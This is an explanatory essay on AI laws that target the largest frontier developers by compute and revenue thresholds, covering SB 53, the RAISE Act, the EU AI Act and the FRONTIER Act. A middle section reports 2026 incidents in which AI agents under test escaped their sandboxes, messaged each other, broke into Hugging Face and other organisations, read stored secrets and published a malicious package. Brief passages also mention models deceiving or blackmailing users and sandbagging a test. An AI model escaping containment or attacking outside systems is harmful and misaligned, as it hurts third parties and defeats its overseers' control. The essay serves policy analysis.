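# Regulating only the largest AI developers first: how thresholds select them and why the idea draws support across parties

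## What it means to regulate the largest AI developers first

Regulating the largest AI developers first means putting the heaviest legal duties on the handful of companies that train the most powerful general-purpose AI models, and few or none on other companies. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws of this kind. The European Union's AI Act includes rules based on a similar idea, and a bill in the US Congress would apply the approach nationwide.

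The harms in question are rare and very large. American legislators use the term "catastrophic risk", which is roughly the risk that a model contributes to mass casualties or to about a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. For example, a model might help someone make a biological weapon, or it might carry out a cyberattack without human direction. The closest EU term is "systemic risk", which covers the large-scale dangers of the most capable general-purpose models.

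### The models and what they cost to train

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, together with a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. To train a model, the developer runs it on many examples, and a procedure adjusts the parameters slightly each time to improve the outputs. A model trained only on card payments may be good at spotting fraud but useless for anything else. A foundation model, such as those behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, is trained on much broader data, and people can adapt it to many different tasks. California's SB 53, archived in the legal database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), similarly defines a foundation model by its broad training data, general output, and adaptability to a wide range of tasks.

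A frontier model is one of the most capable foundation models of its time. There are two ways to make that precise, and they don't always select the same models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose system as frontier if its performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the best, so a model drops out of the category as better ones appear. American legislators have preferred a fixed number. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and a model that meets this definition remains a frontier model even after better ones appear.

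That number is an amount of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single step such as one multiplication. Training compute is a total, like the miles on a car's odometer, and is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which manufacturers give in operations per second.

Nvidia's H100, a chip that many developers have used to train models, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the number formats common in training. One H100 would therefore need more than 3,000 years to perform 10^26 operations. A developer who wants to finish in three or four months has to run tens of thousands of these chips together, find the electricity for them, and employ people who can keep the system running.

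Few companies can pay to build frontier AI systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the cost of these systems at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and the number of American firms building them at five to ten. An early draft of the federal bill, which appeared in June 2026, included a revenue test of $500 million. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the firms it would cover. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) attributes the concentration to the growing amounts of chips and energy needed for each step up in scale. Because both are scarce, regulators can see which companies are scaling up by tracking where they go. The paper also ties this advantage for regulators to a period when scaling up the initial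 training run was the main source of progress.

Far more companies use these models than train them. A hospital that buys a chatbot, or a startup that builds an app on another company's model, ordinarily does no training on this scale and so has no duties as a frontier developer.

### Use, model or company

A legislature that wants to reduce the dangers of AI has to choose what to regulate, usually a use of AI, a model, or the company that develops the model.

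Texas's HB 1709, which legislators considered seriously until March 2025 but did not enact, would have regulated uses of AI. It covered systems whose decisions materially affect a person's access to things like jobs, loans, insurance and education. A bank that let software rank its loan applicants would have had to write a risk-management plan and an assessment of the system's effects. The software's developer and distributor would have had their own paperwork. Only small businesses that used such systems were exempt, so the bill would have applied to many organisations that had never trained a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who think regulating uses is a poor way to handle frontier risks, argue that the bill might have covered an employer for advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Their reading is hostile but not obviously wrong, given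 how broadly the drafters defined a decision.

The best-known American attempt to target models is California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a later amendment added a minimum training cost. Anyone who trained such a model would have had to write a safety plan and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage above $500 million, regardless of the size of their business or what customers wanted the model for.

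A law can also cover a company because of what the company is or spends. Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend this approach, called entity-based regulation, for frontier AI. Their sample wording covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI in the past calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They compare this with finance, where a firm's size helps determine which rules it faces, and contrast it with medicine, where the regulator examines one drug at a time. They favor regulating the company because some of the danger lies outside any particular model. For example, a developer might guard its research so badly that a foreign government steals a powerful training method, or hire a saboteur because it did not vet its staff. A rule about the properties of models would not address either problem.

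Existing laws combine rules based on models, companies and uses. In California, a company becomes a frontier developer by training, or starting to train, a model above the compute threshold. It becomes a large frontier developer, with heavier duties, if it also meets an annual revenue test. The duties extend well beyond the model that triggered them, to matters such as internal governance and the company's in-house use of its models. The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for risky uses, such as hiring, and another for the most capable general-purpose models. "Regulating the largest developers" therefore describes who carries the duties, and a law may identify those companies by their models, their finances, or both.

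### How a threshold sorts companies

All of these laws depend on thresholds. A threshold has three parts: a measurable quantity, a cutoff value, and the duties that apply above it. In the United States, for example, anyone driving a truck rated at 26,001 pounds or more must hold a commercial licence. Weight is only a proxy for danger, since a drunk driver in a small car is more dangerous than a careful driver in a heavy truck. The law uses weight because a truck's rating, unlike its driver's carefulness, is on record before anyone drives it.

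AI laws use training compute, revenue and research spending as stand-ins for what legislators care about, which is whether a model could help to cause a catastrophe. Brundage and colleagues prefer to define the frontier by capability, but they explain that an imperfect stand-in is often easier to administer and communicate, and that companies can better predict whether it will cover them. A developer also has a budget for a training run before it begins, whereas the finished model's capabilities become clear only during training or afterwards. California's legislators evidently had this in mind when they wrote SB 53, which directs the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it.

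Because the measure is only a stand-in for danger, some companies above the line will pose little danger and some below it will pose a good deal. Moving the line reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, while measuring a different quantity changes which companies are misclassified. Critics of these laws may object to one part of the rule and accept another. For example, someone can accept compute as the measure but think the line far too low, or accept the line but think the duties too weak.

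A law can also use several thresholds to sort developers into tiers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, has three, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who co-wrote the bill. Training compute alone determines whether a company is a frontier developer. Tests of revenue and AI spending, set at two levels, then determine which of these developers are "large" or "very large." Developers in the higher tiers must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

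### "Only the largest" and "the largest first"

A law that covers only the largest AI developers may be meant to stay that narrow, or it may be a starting point. Legislators who want to regulate "only the largest" leave out smaller developers because they think those developers' models can't do the kind of damage the law addresses, or that the burden on them would outweigh the benefit. Legislators who want to regulate "the largest first" start with the companies at the frontier and extend the rules later if experience gives them reason to.

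A law meant to cover only the largest AI developers can look identical, when a governor signs it, to one meant to cover them first and others later. The difference matters when a small company trains a dangerous model, because only the second approach anticipates regulating that company. It also affects who supports the law. A startup might support a law that will only ever apply to its giant competitors but be wary of the same law as a first step toward wider regulation. Someone worried about dangerous models that are cheap to train could have the opposite reaction.

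SB 53 treats regulating the largest developers partly as a first step and partly as a lasting focus. In its opening findings, the legislature said it wanted to track the frontier while sparing smaller companies behind it. It added that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that additional legislation may then be needed. But the findings place no duty on anyone, and the yearly review is meant to keep the law's focus where it is. The Department of Technology is to recommend definitions that continue to cover models at the frontier and "well-resourced" developers, with its first assessment due by 1 January 2027. Wider coverage would take another law, and SB 53 sets no date for considering one.

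The FRONTIER Act is closer to regulating only the largest developers than to regulating them first. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes one of its sponsors, the Florida Republican Scott Franklin, praising it for "focusing only on the handful of companies" at the leading edge. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, a new official in the Commerce Department could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. The summary mentions no power to lower them. Raising the thresholds would keep the group of covered companies small as the industry grows. As introduced, the bill would also preempt, or override, new state requirements for AI developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. That would remove one way that regulation might spread to smaller firms.

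Regulation can also proceed in stages by changing the requirements while the list of companies stays the same. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) advises governments to start by holding frontier developers to broad principles and to write more specific rules as regulators learn more about the field.

Even a law that covers only the largest developers leaves plenty of other AI law in place for everyone else. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado points out that discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data fall under a separate layer of law that governs how people use a system. She wants to keep the layers separate so that the frontier category doesn't become a catch-all. For example, a lender in Colorado may have duties under that state's law on automated decisions but none under any frontier law.

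### Where the main laws stand

Of the three state laws, only California's is already in force. It took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). New York's governor first signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, then signed an amended final version in March 2026 that aligned its key definitions with California's (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*). Illinois followed in July (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, but Illinois's safety-framework and audit duties start at the beginning of 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

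The federal bill is in a weaker position. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that it was introduced on 23 July 2026 and is with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. By 1 December, Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte of California, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If the bill has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

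| Instrument | Jurisdiction | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | European Union | Final passage May 2024 | In force, with duties starting in stages |
| SB 53 | California | Signature 29 September 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | New York | Signature 19 December 2025; final amendment 27 March 2026 | Passed; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 | Illinois | Signature 6 July 2026 | Passed; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
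| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | United States (federal) | Introduction 23 July 2026 | Pending in the House |

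## The case for starting with the largest developers

Supporters have several reasons for putting duties on the largest developers first. Some concern where new dangers come from, and others are practical, such as who can pay for precautions and how many companies a government can monitor. One kind of reason can hold when the other doesn't. For example, if dangerous models became cheap to train, monitoring five companies would still be easy but much less useful.

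### New abilities appear first at the frontier

The argument from danger goes roughly like this:

1. Abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems, appear first in the models that cost the most to train.
2. Developers can't reliably predict which abilities a new model will have, and testing every new model for all of them would be slow and expensive.
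3. Only a few companies can afford to train the most expensive models.
4. Therefore, a government that wants to catch a dangerous ability early should start with those companies.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published the month after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, describes compute thresholds as a filter. Developers would test every model above the threshold for abilities such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon, and the government would restrict a model only if the tests found something. In 2024 the threshold could have been set between GPT-4 and the expected size of GPT-5. The government could have raised the threshold if the GPT-5 generation had proved harmless.

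The first premise was largely a forecast at the time, but government testers have since found support for it, at least in hacking. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing, in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both are closed models, meaning that the developer keeps the trained parameters to itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and run it. It was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but CAISI found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Neither result bears on biological weapons, where supporters of the argument are still extrapolating.

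The premise also holds better for companies than for individual models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered the model. But OpenAI was clearly a frontier company.

### Who can pay, and who is spared

The argument about cost is that a company able to pay for a frontier training run can also pay to test the model and document the results, while a much smaller company might not survive the same expense. So if someone has to go first, it should be the large company. If testing and paperwork cost $10 million per model, for example, they would add 2% to the cost of a $500 million model but put many startups out of business.

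Those figures are only illustrative, and good ones are hard to find. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, says compliance would be a small fraction of development costs but does not measure it. The claim is plausible for reports and safety plans but less obviously true of delays. After its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold and described the setback to its research as significant. A law that could force such a delay would be a burden even for the largest developers.

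A large company may also refuse to comply even when it can afford to. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British policy, warns that AI companies might leave the UK rather than meet requirements that they don't already follow elsewhere. This risk is smaller for California and the EU because their markets are bigger.

Belfield also points out that no university group, open-source project or startup could raise the money for the frontier runs he expects, so a sufficiently high threshold would spare all of them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that a threshold based on development cost could limit regulators' attention to capital-intensive models, which would ease worries about barriers to competition. The Transformer article compares thresholds with the main alternative, measuring every model's dangerous abilities directly. Direct measurement might catch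 a few dangerous models that a compute filter would miss, but it would also require thousands of evaluations of models that nobody has reason to fear, and small developers would have to pay for many of them.

Exempting small developers from regulation makes sense only if their models are fairly harmless. Belfield assumes that progress will keep coming from ever larger training runs, and says his proposals would be much less compelling if scaling stopped working or better algorithms made powerful models cheap.

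### Why Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company

This leaves open whether the law should apply to the expensive model or to the company that made it. Ball, a policy analyst who later worked in the White House science office, and Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, make the fullest case for regulating the company. They begin with the flaws in the alternatives.

Rules about how AI is used come too late for some of the dangers that concern supporters of starting with the largest developers. If a model learns to deceive people during training, a business that later buys access to it will have little chance of noticing the problem, let alone fixing it. A rule telling customers how to use a model responsibly won't help much if the model tries to blackmail them. Legislators would also have to guess which uses of a general-purpose system will turn out to be dangerous.

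Rules about models have different problems. Training compute is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do. A law could name dangerous properties directly, but researchers disagree about how to measure some of them, such as a tendency to deceive. Such tendencies may also emerge halfway through training, when they are hardest to detect. And if a developer comes under the law by discovering a dangerous property, it has a reason not to look for one.

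A rule about single models would miss other dangers besides stolen research and saboteurs. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer with a very capable agent (an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself) that has no secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that does. Each might be tolerable alone but not in combination with the other. A developer might also run hundreds of small models in parallel, each far below any compute threshold, or use its best model only in-house to trade on financial markets. In the trading case, the risk would depend partly on the staff, the trading strategy and the other software involved.

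Ball and Ramakrishnan base their positive case on a comparison with finance and medicine. Once a drug has left the factory, the manufacturer can do little to make it more dangerous, whereas a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe account risky overnight. They think frontier AI is more like banking, because developers keep changing their models, attackers keep finding new ways to trick the models, and one compromised system can spoil others, as when a developer uses a flawed model to train the next one or to monitor its own security. Safety therefore depends on what the company continues to do. If a developer quietly abolished an internal safety check, its models would not change, but the public would have reason to want to know.

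Regulating the company also means that nobody has to decide whether an updated model counts as new, as they would if developers had to file a report for each new model. Under the approach that Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer, a developer would report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in any of its systems. It would also report between those dates if it was about to make an especially risky decision.

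The obvious way to evade such a law is to split AI spending among subsidiaries so that none crosses the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law has dealt with this tactic before. Banking regulators, for instance, look at who controls a group of firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that an attempt would be easy to spot with so few companies at the frontier, which seems right as long as the number stays small.

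They don't want company-level rules to be the only AI regulation, and they set aside narrow systems such as those that process insurance claims. They also don't say how heavy the duties should be, and they say they may disagree with each other about the details. The structure would fit anything from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face, so someone can accept the whole argument and still think a particular bill goes much too far. They accept that a law could use a model to decide which companies it covers and then regulate the company's wider conduct, roughly as California did. They call that a possible intermediate step toward a trigger based on what the company spends.

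### What happened in the summer of 2026

A year after Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote, several developers discovered that their own agents had broken into other organisations' computers.

The worst known case began with hacking exercises at OpenAI. The company ran its agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) without ordinary internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main driver was a research model that the company never intended to release. Agents could install software through an internal server, and they used flaws in it to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. From 10 July, agents looking for ways to pass their exercises used exposed passwords and previously unknown software flaws to get into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded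 four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

OpenAI had warnings before the break-in. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided the tests could continue. OpenAI already used software to monitor many of its models' written reasoning, but not in these tests. It later estimated that the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

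Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI said five days later that its models were behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Anthropic then searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its Claude models had broken into three organisations, beginning in April. The cause was more mundane than at OpenAI. Anthropic and Irregular, a contractor that ran the tests, had misunderstood each other, so machines that should have been offline were connected to the internet. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, and it mostly treated real companies as part of the test. In one run it published a malicious software package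 on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the break-ins until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third when it published. Axios reports that Meta has also disclosed hacking of real systems during pre-release tests.

These cases fit Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument well. No customer was involved, so rules about how a bank or an employer uses AI would not have applied. (Ordinary computer-crime law might still apply, and Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement.) Controls on the released product would not have helped either, because the companies had switched those controls off for testing. Anthropic says its standard safeguards would have blocked what Claude did. When OpenAI repeated its exercises with the set-up ChatGPT customers get, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure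 fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons.

In each case the harm came from work inside the developer, though not always before release, since one of the models involved, Claude Opus 4.7, was also a commercial product. A compute threshold that applied from the start of training might have covered OpenAI's research model. But a rule about the properties of models would not have corrected any of the mistakes, which were a vulnerable software server, a poor decision by on-call staff and confusion with a contractor.

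The incidents are weaker evidence for some other claims. The known damage was far below a billion dollars, and nobody died. The incidents also don't show that large developers are more careless than small ones, since the companies that searched their records and published the results were large, and nobody has reported a comparable search of small developers' records. They complicate the idea of testing every frontier model for dangerous abilities, because in these cases the testing itself was dangerous. And California's SB 53 had been in force for six months by July, so a law aimed at the largest developers evidently doesn't always prevent this kind of failure.

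### Watching and learning from a few companies

Governments employ few people who understand frontier AI, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that expertise to stay scarce even if regulators have enough money. A regulator that spreads its experts over thousands of companies will learn little about any one of them. If most of the serious risk comes from five to ten companies, it makes sense to focus the experts on those. Belfield adds that each of these companies can do a frontier training run only once or twice a year, so there are few major runs to scrutinize.

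A short list of companies can still generate an enormous amount of activity. Anthropic's 141,006 runs came from just one kind of test. OpenAI's own staff misjudged what they were looking at, even with full access and an alarm going off. A dozen civil servants reading the logs would not have done better, and they would have to rely on the company's reports or on outside specialists.

Brundage and colleagues, who include both Ball and Ramakrishnan, favor the specialists. They propose that private auditors get deep access to confidential information and examine the company as a whole, including its in-house use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack illustrates why the terms of access matter. OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how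 its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), it asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That window leaves out the sighting in May, the alarm in June and the agents' takeover of an OpenAI research cluster on 19 July. To its credit, OpenAI disclosed all three itself, but an auditor with legal powers could have chosen its own dates.

Starting with a few companies also lets a government learn before it commits itself. This argument assumes that nobody yet knows which safety rules work, and that a bad rule does less damage when it covers six companies than when it covers six thousand. Ball and Ramakrishnan go further and suggest that reducing uncertainty about the risks may be the main job of frontier regulation for now. There was some encouraging evidence of such learning in the summer of 2026, when a disclosure by OpenAI led Anthropic to search its own records. Within days, Anthropic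 found break-ins that at least two of the victims had missed.

But lessons from the largest companies may not apply to small ones. A rule that every serious alarm must reach a staffed security team within minutes is reasonable for OpenAI but useless for a startup with nine employees. If a government later extends the rules to smaller developers, it will have to repeat some of its learning.

### Everyday harms

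One objection is that most of the harm AI does today comes from everyday use of ordinary systems. A landlord's screening software may turn away good tenants because of their race, or a teenager may use an app to make fake nude pictures of a classmate. Neither case requires a frontier model or causes close to a billion dollars in damage, and a law on catastrophic risk does not help the people affected.

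Supporters mostly concede the point but don't think it weakens their case. The Transformer article says that compute thresholds are poorly suited to sexual imagery and racial bias, and that these problems need other measures. *From Turing to Tomorrow* treats frontier rules as an addition to rules on particular uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that identity fraud and child sexual abuse material are already illegal, whatever tools the offender uses.

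The point that a frontier law leaves room for other laws is a good answer to anyone who thinks such a law is a mistake because it is narrow. A building code isn't a mistake because it leaves out food hygiene. The point is a weaker answer to someone worried about priorities. Legislators have limited time, and after passing one AI law they may feel they have dealt with AI. Some supporters of frontier rules also dislike the broader laws that would address discrimination. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some regulation of uses may be justified, but they think bills like Texas's HB 1709 would burden millions of harmless activities. A tenant who wants a law against discrimination has reason to be suspicious when they say that a frontier law leaves room for one. Still, the tenant would gain nothing if legislators dropped the frontier law, and a housing law would not have stopped OpenAI's agents.

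### Abilities spread within months

The more serious objection is that other developers catch up with the companies that first develop dangerous abilities, partly by training on the outputs of those companies' models and partly by using more efficient methods. Some then publish their models for anyone to download.

The research group Epoch AI tracks how far open-weight models trail closed ones, using an index that combines the results of many tests into one score. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release. Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations, roughly a seventeenth of the 10^26 threshold in American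 laws.

Estimates for hacking vary:

| Who measured | What they compared | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's earlier internal figure for hacking was 6 to 10 months, so by its measure the gap has shrunk. Epoch's figures for general ability show no such trend. The true gap may also be wider than four months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and found that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applies to Epoch's index, the real delay is closer to eight months, which is still a short time to rewrite a law.

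Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, a successor to the model CAISI tested, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users, for roughly $1,000 each. OpenAI expects that many outside models, including open-source ones, will soon match the abilities its agents showed in July.

Supporters can reply that a few months' notice is worth having. If the law makes the leading developers look for and report dangerous abilities, software companies and hospitals can start preparing before those abilities reach everyone. The law's value then depends partly on what people do with the warning. AISI has cautioned that the shorter gap between frontier and open-weight models leaves defenders less time to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

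It is also unclear whether open-weight models make things worse on balance. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, and its chief executive argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also quotes a critic who calls this claim overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a criminal gang can.

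Ball and Ramakrishnan think company-level rules would still be necessary if dangerous abilities had spread, because the newest risks would keep appearing at the frontier, but they don't claim that such rules would be enough. They write that they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate everyone else.

### Whether a second step would follow

Another worry is that a narrow first step will be the last. This is partly ordinary politics, since attention moves on and companies that the law leaves out will fight to stay out. But the case for starting narrow also makes the law harder to expand. A legislature that lowers the threshold to cover smaller developers loses much of what made the first law attractive. The newly covered companies can less easily afford to comply, the same few experts have more companies to watch, and some of those companies are startups that the law's sponsors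 promised to spare.

Supporters don't agree on whether the threshold should rise or fall over time. Belfield says the 10^26 threshold should rise so that it keeps covering only a few systems. The Transformer article leaves open whether thresholds should eventually go up, to stay at the frontier, or down, because smaller models will acquire the same abilities. There are reasons for both, which makes it hard for a legislature to promise in advance how the threshold will change.

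Perhaps the second step shouldn't be a lower threshold. If only a manageable number of companies behind the frontier posed a particular danger, Ball and Ramakrishnan think separate company-level rules could cover them. If the danger spread to anyone with a computer, governments might be tempted to restrict who can possess powerful models. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry about the effect on personal liberty and doubt that such restrictions would work without close cooperation between countries. They are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure from AI-assisted attacks, and a government can start doing that without deciding which developers to regulate.

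## How a training-compute threshold picks out models

A compute threshold is useful only if a developer can work out before training starts whether the model will exceed it. For most models this takes a few lines of arithmetic, and an outsider who knows the model's size and the amount of training data can often do it too.

### Estimating training compute

For the language models behind chatbots, the usual estimate is:

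training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, typically a short word or part of a longer one. For each token in the training data, the computer runs the model forwards to predict the token, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). It then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

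Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

A training run of 9.6 × 10^25 operations is 4% below the American threshold of 10^26. Training the same model on 42 trillion tokens would raise the total to about 1.01 × 10^26, and it would count as a frontier model, though users would be unlikely to notice a difference between the two versions.

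A model with fewer parameters can take more compute to train than a larger one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe a model with 600 million parameters whose developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10^23 operations. Another model in the guidelines is six times as large but took 7.5 × 10^22 operations, because its developer used far less data.

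The formula assumes that the model uses all its parameters on every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of them for each token, so only the active parameters go into the formula. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion for each token takes about as much compute per token as an ordinary model with 50 billion.

A developer can also start from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilization

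Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that the developer achieves in practice. It is well below 100%, partly because chips spend time waiting for data from one another. An Nvidia H100 with a peak of about 10^15 operations a second and a utilization of 40% does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, 10^26 operations take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $140 million.

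The same assumptions give these figures for the main thresholds in use:

| Training compute | Chip-hours | Rent at $2 an hour | Time on 25,000 chips | Legal significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 69,000 | $140,000 | Under 3 hours | EU guide to what counts as a general-purpose model |
| 10^25 | 6.9 million | $14 million | 12 days | EU presumption of systemic risk |
| 10^26 | 69 million | $140 million | 116 days | Frontier model in American state laws |

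Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, estimate half as much: $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. They assume a chip rents for $1.80 an hour, which they call rather optimistic, and their totals imply that each chip does about 7 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Either way, these sums cover only the computing for the final training run. They exclude salaries, data and earlier experiments, which helps to explain why Ball and Ramakrishnan's estimate for a frontier system is higher.

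### Where 10^26 and 10^25 came from

The American threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies to tell the federal government about any model that took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" to train. They also had to report how they protected the model's parameters from theft and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous.

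The order did not explain why it used 10^26. It told the Commerce Department to write a definition and update it regularly, and the number applied in the meantime. This threshold left out every model then on the market. Heim and Koessler say that it was designed to capture future models, and that by July 2024 no developer had officially reported crossing it.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's legislators had already used its threshold in SB 1047. They used it again in SB 53, and New York adopted it when it aligned its definitions with California's. The number was a stopgap in an order about reporting, and a cabinet secretary could have changed it. Now that it is fixed in state law, changing it in California takes another act of the legislature. Some models had probably exceeded the threshold before SB 53 passed.

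The order had a second, much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as viral genomes. SB 53 has no equivalent. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether such a threshold makes sense. Specialized biological tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to include them would cover many more developers. There is also less evidence that a biological model's abilities depend on compute, since data quality matters a great deal.

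The European threshold has a clearer rationale. The AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The leading models were roughly at that scale when legislators were negotiating the Act in 2023. According to Heim and Koessler, one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, had officially crossed the threshold by July 2024, and outside estimates put GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra above it too.

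Europe set its threshold at the frontier, and the United States set its just beyond. Heim and Koessler see a case for each. Models beyond the frontier may have dangerous abilities nobody has seen before, so they are the most important to include. Models at the frontier may already show warning signs, and a government may not want to take the developer's word that they are harmless. A threshold below the frontier would give a larger margin of safety, but it would burden many developers whose models turn out to pose little risk.

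Heim and Koessler report that the compute used in notable training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, developers go from the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations to California's of 10^26 in only about 20 months. Some models fall between the two. Austria's telecoms regulator estimates that training Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, according to *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, an article in a German trade magazine. The EU presumes that a model trained with that much compute poses systemic risk, but California does not class it as a frontier model.

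The Commission can change the European threshold through a delegated act, without reopening the law. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. By April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

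### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, both then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, give the most careful defense of using compute as a stand-in for risk.

One reason to base the threshold on training compute is that developers know it before training, but get test results only later. That matters because a regulator may want them to tighten their security before there is a powerful model to steal. The number of users, another possible measure, becomes clear only after release.

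Models trained with more compute also tend to be more capable. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between training compute and a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts its data. Loss generally falls as compute increases, and models with lower loss tend to be better at useful tasks. A more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it, and its failures matter more because people rely on it more.

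A training-compute threshold is hard to evade because a developer that cuts compute while using the same methods gets a weaker model. If a law instead applied to models that scored above 80% on some test, a developer could train its model to do badly on that test while keeping the abilities the test was supposed to detect. Over time, better methods can produce equally capable models with less compute, but Heim and Koessler regard this as ordinary technical progress, not evasion.

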